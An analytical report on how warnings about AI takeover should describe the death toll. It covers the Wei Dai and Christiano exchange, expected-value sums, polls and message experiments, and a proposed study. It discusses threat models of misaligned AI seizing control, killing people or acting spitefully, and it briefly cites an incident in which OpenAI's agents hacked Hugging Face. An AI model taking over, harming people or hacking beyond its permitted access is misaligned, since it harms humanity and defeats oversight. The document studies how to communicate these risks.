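Amodei has not hidden the danger entirely. He signed the 2023 statement, which mentions extinction, and he gave a number when asked for one. Bensinger works for MIRI, Anthropic's policies anger him, and he chose the quotations. But he proposed a fair way to judge an organisation that says different things in different places. He would average its statements, giving more weight to the most visible ones, and ask whether they would leave someone who knew nothing about AI well informed.

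Anthropic does badly on this test if its scariest forecasts appear deep in essays and interviews while its announcements sound like ordinary business. The test is also a problem for MIRI, which put "everyone dies" on a book cover and explained on a website that it was not claiming complete certainty.

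## Whether talk of survival makes people complacent

An accurate warning can still do harm if listeners take comfort from the wrong part of it. In mid-2023, soon after the extinction statement, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, raised this problem with Christiano in the comments on a blog post by Soares. Christiano had just argued that misaligned AI might care slightly about people, and that a takeover had about a 50% chance of killing billions of them. Dai feared that this would leave readers too relaxed.

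### Dai's exchange with Christiano

Dai thought that someone considering only their own interests would hear "50% chance of death and 50% alive and well for a long time". That might not sound so bad to them compared with halting AI development indefinitely, since without advanced AI they would probably die of old age.

Dai wondered whether "misaligned AI kills everyone because it doesn't care at all" might be a reasonable "lie-to-children" for many audiences, meaning a false but useful simplification, such as telling pupils that electrons circle an atom's nucleus like planets. He believed the full case was far too complicated for most people because it involved simulations, trade with distant civilisations and futures full of suffering. He thought the simple story at least left people about as worried as they should be, and asked whether Christiano found it too alarming.

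Christiano replied that he objected to the simple message because it was wrong, not because it was too alarming. He thought a 50% chance that misaligned AI would kill everyone was "practically as alarming" as a 95% chance, and a much more reasonable best guess. He doubted that anyone should tell adults such lies, and was sure that nobody should insist on them in an argument.

Dai then said he regretted mentioning lies-to-children. He had meant to explain why he felt less urge than Christiano to disagree with Soares, not to recommend lying. But he still thought "50%" was not alarming enough, because of what might happen to the survivors.

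He argued that an AI that picked up a trace of human kindness might equally pick up a trace of human cruelty, such as enjoying an enemy's suffering or exercising power for its own sake. He said that from a purely selfish point of view, he might prefer a misaligned AI to kill everyone and take his chances with copies of himself elsewhere in a vast universe, though he was very confused about how to think about this.

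Christiano agreed that an AI might want things for humans that they would hate, and said his 50% already included deaths from that cause. But he expected spite to be much rarer in AI systems than in people, because he could not see how it would help a system do well in training. Dai suggested that systems trained alongside rivals might develop spite, or that developers might produce it by accident while trying to teach an AI about justice. Christiano did not think misaligned AI accounted for most of the risk of terrible suffering in the future, so he saw little reason to mention that risk whenever he discussed a takeover.

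They also disagreed about how much more alarming a higher chance of death should be. It seemed obvious to Dai that a 95% chance of death should be almost twice as alarming as a 50% chance. Christiano guessed that losing control of the future with a 50% chance of dying was about 70% as alarming as losing it with a 90% chance. He thought the difference was tiny compared with the variation in whether people believed a takeover could happen at all.

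Another commenter thought the two men had different alternatives to death in mind. Christiano was describing "50% extinction, 50% not-extinction", while Dai feared that readers would hear "50% extinction, 50% utopia". A 50% risk of extinction is clearly enough to require action if the alternative is bare survival, but the exact odds matter much more if the alternative is utopia. The commenter felt alarmed once a risk passed a certain threshold, and would protect their house from a flood whether its chance was 30% or 80%.

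Christiano mentioned the loss of control in the same sentence as his 50% estimate. But Dai pointed out that Christiano had also written at length about AI respecting the wishes of weaker creatures, which to Dai sounded like a small utopia for the people the AI spared. Someone else replied, and Christiano agreed, that an AI caring slightly about humans does not guarantee them good lives, because it might have other, stronger preferences about them.

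In this exchange, both men spoke of a 50% chance of "killing everyone", although Christiano had first given the figure for a takeover that killed billions. These outcomes are very different for humanity but can look much the same to someone worried about their own life. If a takeover were certain to kill half of all people at random, each person would have a 50% chance of dying, but the chance of extinction would be zero.

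Dai accepted that he might be worrying too much and suggested they try to find out what readers had taken from Christiano's comment.

### How the death rate could sway a selfish choice

Dai's worry is easier to assess with numbers. Suppose that building superintelligence brings a 50% chance of a takeover, and that everyone gets a very long life if there is no takeover. A person's chance of a long life is then

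P(no takeover) + P(takeover) × P(surviving a takeover)

If a takeover kills 95% of people and the rest live long lives, this is 52.5% (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.05). If it kills half and the rest live long lives, it is 75% (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.50).

If the alternative to building superintelligence is never building it and living an ordinary lifespan, someone who considers an ordinary lifespan 60% as good as a very long one would refuse the gamble at 52.5% but accept it at 75%. Someone who considers it 80% as good would refuse both times, and someone who considers it 40% as good would accept both times. The death rate therefore changes the decision only for people who value an ordinary lifespan at between 52.5% and 75% of a very long one. Dai is right that such people could exist and would want an accurate figure.

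A takeover is still bad for all of them. Even when it kills only half of humanity, it lowers each person's chance of a long life from 100% to 50%. A selfish person should therefore want developers to prevent a takeover first, if the delay is not too long. Suppose waiting ten years would cut the chance of a takeover from 50% to 20%. The last column of the table shows how high a person's chance of dying during those ten years would have to be for building at once to give them a better chance of a long life.

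| Deaths in a takeover | Chance of a long life if AI is built now | Chance if it is built in ten years, for those still alive | Risk of dying while waiting at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 52.5% | 81% | 35% |
| 50% | 75% | 90% | 17% |

Most 40-year-olds have only a few percent chance of dying within ten years, so they would do better to wait whether a takeover killed 95% of people or half. Someone old enough to have a 25% chance of dying in that time would do better to wait if a takeover killed 95%, but to build at once if it killed half. Someone with a serious illness and a 50% chance of dying would do better to build at once in both cases. The table leaves out the value of the ordinary years people would enjoy while waiting, which would make waiting somewhat more attractive.

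The most doubtful assumption is that survivors would live well. Suppose a takeover kills half of humanity, and half of the survivors have lives as bad as a good long life is good. Building superintelligence then gives a person a 62.5% chance of a good long life and a 12.5% chance of a terrible one. Subtracting the second from the first makes the gamble worth 50% of a guaranteed good long life. That is slightly less than the 52.5% it would be worth if a takeover killed 95% of people and the rest lived well. So an honest warning about survivors should also cover how they might live. Christiano's 50% does not include this.

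People may also be less tempted by the gamble than these sums imply. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that a research firm ran in July and August 2026. Participants did not believe many of the "miraculous claims" in a pro-AI script, including its claims about longer lives. Someone who doubts that AI will bring a very long life has little selfish reason to risk a takeover.

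Most people also don't think only of themselves. In *Study Report*, Travis M. describes a survey of 403 Americans in October 2025 for the website Clearer Thinking. Of these, 43% were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, while only 2.4% were more concerned about the effects on their own lives. A parent who would accept a 25% risk of death for themselves might not accept it for their children.

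One commenter on Dai's exchange thought a 50% chance of death might motivate people more than a 90% chance, because at 90% so many things could each cause extinction that preventing one would achieve little. For example, if three independent dangers each had a 50% chance of killing everyone, the total risk would be 87.5%, and removing one would lower it only to 75%. If there were just one such danger, removing it would lower the risk from 50% to zero.

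This is a good reason not to describe a takeover as nearly inevitable, but it doesn't apply to estimates of how deadly a takeover would be. If a safety measure cuts the chance of a takeover by ten percentage points, it lowers each person's risk of death by 9.5 points when a takeover kills 95% of people, but by only five points when it kills half. Preventing a takeover therefore matters more the deadlier it would be. Listeners may still give up when they hear "90%", whether it refers to the probability of a takeover or the probability of dying in one.

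### What overclaiming could cost

Christiano thought that putting the chance of death after a takeover at 100% instead of 50% added little to the case for caution, because a takeover would be frightening and irreversible anyway. Arguing for the higher figure also drew people who feared AI into debates where he thought they looked unreasonable. Someone who finds "everyone dies" absurd may stop listening before hearing the better-supported claim that AI could take control.

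If the milder warning is 70% as alarming, as Christiano guessed, a speaker would have to convince about 1.4 times as many people with it to cause the same total alarm. For example, if 35 listeners in 100 would believe that everyone will die, 50 would have to believe the milder warning (50 × 0.70 = 35). If alarm instead rose in proportion to the probability of death, as Dai thought it should, and the two warnings put that probability at 95% and 50%, about 67 would have to believe the milder one. These figures hold only if people who don't believe a warning feel no alarm. The milder warning can therefore be less frightening and still as effective, but only a test with real audiences could show how many more people would believe it.

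Overclaiming can also divide allies. In the same discussion, someone who shared many of MIRI's concerns complained that he has to distance himself publicly from people linked to a movement when they keep making claims he strongly disagrees with, which he thought was bad for everyone. Another participant replied that he should just say where he disagreed, since people can work together without reaching the same conclusions. The first participant then asked the other to choose strategies that depended less on the reasoning he considered mistaken, and offered to do the same.

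Some members of the public do reject extinction in particular. A survey by the research group Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with the 2023 extinction statement. The group's *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 23.4% of those who disagreed rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though some of them accepted that it might pose other risks. A warning about an AI takeover that leaves survivors might persuade some of these people. But a larger share of those who disagreed said that other problems should come first, and telling them that many people would survive could make AI seem even less urgent.

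### Experiments on AI warnings

The largest experiments examined whether fear of extinction causes a different kind of complacency, in which people care less about the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, recruited 10,800 people online for three experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

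The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the rise was 0.31 points, but that rise was no longer statistically significant once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. They had registered 69 in advance, and with that many, three or four would be likely to pass the usual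 5% threshold by chance even if none were true.

Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently. In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points out of five. The best evidence of distraction came from the second experiment, where people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten. That result narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

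This suggests that worrying about one danger does not make people worry less about others. But the experiments measured reactions to a few headlines, not to years of news coverage. A later review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), adds that the findings do not settle whether talk of extinction affects institutions, funding and regulators. For example, a legislator with time for only one AI bill has to choose between dangers, even if voters can worry about several.

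The experiments' main gap for Dai's question is that no group read about a takeover with survivors. But reading about existential risk instead of nothing moved opinion by only a quarter of a point out of five, so changing how many people die in the warning would probably move it by less.

Campaigners have run most of the newer message tests. One is *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work for the Seismic Foundation and two other organisations and want to mobilise the public behind AI regulation. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition.

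Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

A ranking shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them changes minds. Even the lowest-ranked message may be persuasive. People can also be wrong about what would make them act, and three messages are a small sample of the ways to describe existential risk. But if the ranking reflects real effects, campaigners may gain more by choosing a different subject than by adjusting the number of deaths in a warning about takeover.

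Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the warning "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may fail because reminders of death make people defensive and lead them to dismiss the message. They base this on psychological research in other areas, and acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that it happens with AI. They also argue that people find it hard to relate to dangers unlike any they have experienced. That would be as much of a problem for a warning about life under AI rule as for one about extinction.

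The 2026 focus groups support the point about experience. Engagious ran "dial tests" with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these tests, people typically turn a dial up or down to show how they feel about a message as they hear it. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

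In August, the firm replaced those warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says people stopped seeing the future dangers as implausible fearmongering. This suggests that a real incident can make a warning more credible even if the warning still predicts the same number of deaths.

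However, the summary gives no sample size or effect size, and its aim was to find a persuasive case for regulation. The August script also included an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, so the new example may not explain the whole change.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a talk at Harvard in March 2026 in which Soares argued that AI threatens human extinction. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, before taking questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed surveys both before and after the event.

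The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered them. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

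*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is only weak evidence that such a talk persuades people, because it had no comparison group, the audience had chosen to come, and Soares and Kestin wrote the paper themselves. Some people may also have given higher answers because they felt the occasion called for it.

The answers from before the talk are more useful for Dai's question. At that point, 93% of the 89 respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but only 57% put the combined risk at 40% or more. So at least 36% supported making this a priority while putting the combined risk below 40%. This fits Christiano's view that 50% is alarming enough, at least among people interested enough to attend.

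### Public concern and support for rules

What people already worry about limits how much difference a change of wording could make. In an early YouGov poll of 20,810 American adults, 19% were very concerned that AI would end the human race, and another 27% were somewhat concerned. At least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people.

In the Clearer Thinking survey, Travis M. found that people worried most about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control, out of 16 possible problems with AI. Superintelligence and giving AI more and more control ranked lower, though the average participant was at least somewhat concerned about both. The list did not include extinction, so the survey can't show whether people fear it more than losing control.

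Support for safeguards is much higher than fear of extinction. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely US voters by the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that supports regulating AI. In the poll, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation. Engagious also found that participants in its first round supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks.

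If people support safety rules without expecting AI to kill them, telling them that some people would survive a takeover is unlikely to make them oppose those rules. But people give up nothing by telling a pollster they support an off switch. Complacency would matter more for a policy such as a long halt to AI development, which could delay new medicines and cost some people money.

### Fear and uncertainty in other fields

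Research on health and safety campaigns offers some evidence on whether more frightening messages work better. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 127 papers covering about 27,000 people. It found that frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by a modest 0.3 standard deviations on average. Messages worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger, and the review found no circumstances in which fear backfired.

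These findings count against the idea that people will dismiss any warning about death. They don't show that "everyone dies" works better than "many people might die", since a message can be frightening without predicting that everyone dies. Messages worked better when they told people what to do, which supports the commenter who thought a hopeless forecast would motivate people less. But most of the campaigns concerned things people could do for themselves, such as getting a vaccine. Nobody can prevent an AI takeover alone, so a campaigner has to persuade people that laws or treaties could work.

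Researchers have separately tested whether admitting uncertainty makes people trust a speaker less. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles and colleagues (2020) report five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. They told participants about quantities such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Giving a numerical range reduced trust in the figure and its source only slightly, but saying in words that the figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more.

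This suggests that someone who thinks extinction is uncertain could say "between 10% and 50%" without losing much trust, and that a number might work better than a vague caveat. But unlike a range for last month's unemployment, which comes from measurements, a range for P(extinction | takeover) comes from guesses about minds that don't exist yet. The experiments also didn't test what happens when an audience hears a confident claim and later learns that other experts reject it, which is what worried Christiano.

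### An experiment that could settle the dispute

No known experiment compares a warning of extinction with a warning of a takeover that people might survive. A good one would tell every participant the same account of how AI could seize power and the same probability that it would, and vary only the description of what happened afterwards.

| Group | What participants would read about a takeover |
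|---|---|
| A | It would kill everyone |
| B | It has an even chance of killing everyone; otherwise people would survive but never regain control |
| C | The same as B, with survivors living long and comfortable lives |
| D | The same as B, with survivors confined to shelters for the rest of their lives |
| E | An article on an unrelated subject |

Researchers would ask the participants who had read about a takeover to describe how the survivors would live. If group B's answers resembled group C's, that would confirm Dai's fear that people hear "50% die" as "50% live happily". If they were closer to group D's, his fear would look exaggerated.

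All the groups would then say how worried they were and whether they would support a ten-year halt to AI development even if it delayed new medicines. They could also choose how much of their payment to donate to a campaign for such a halt, because donating shows more commitment than ticking a box. Christiano would expect groups A and B to respond almost equally strongly, while Dai would expect a clear difference.

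To test whether overclaiming does harm, half of each takeover group would next read a comment from a researcher who fears a takeover but thinks many people would survive it. Participants would rate how much they trusted the original warning and answer the questions about AI again a month later. If trust fell much further in group A than in group B, and support for a halt fell with it, Christiano's concern about credibility would be justified.

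The experiment would have to be large. If "everyone dies" raises concern by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, as in the third experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, and the milder warning has 70% of that effect, the difference between them is 0.075 points. If the standard deviation of answers is about one point, a common rule of thumb for a reliable test gives about 2,800 people per group (16 ÷ 0.075²), or 14,000 in all. If concern instead rises in proportion to the probability of death, the difference between 95% and 50% would be about 0.12 points, and roughly 1,100 people per group would be enough. A smaller test that found no difference could have missed one.

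Participants should also report their age and health. If selfish calculation causes the complacency Dai feared, older and seriously ill people should lose the most enthusiasm for a halt when they learn they might survive a takeover. A similar drop among healthy 30-year-olds would need another explanation, such as a general feeling that a danger can't be so serious if people might survive it.
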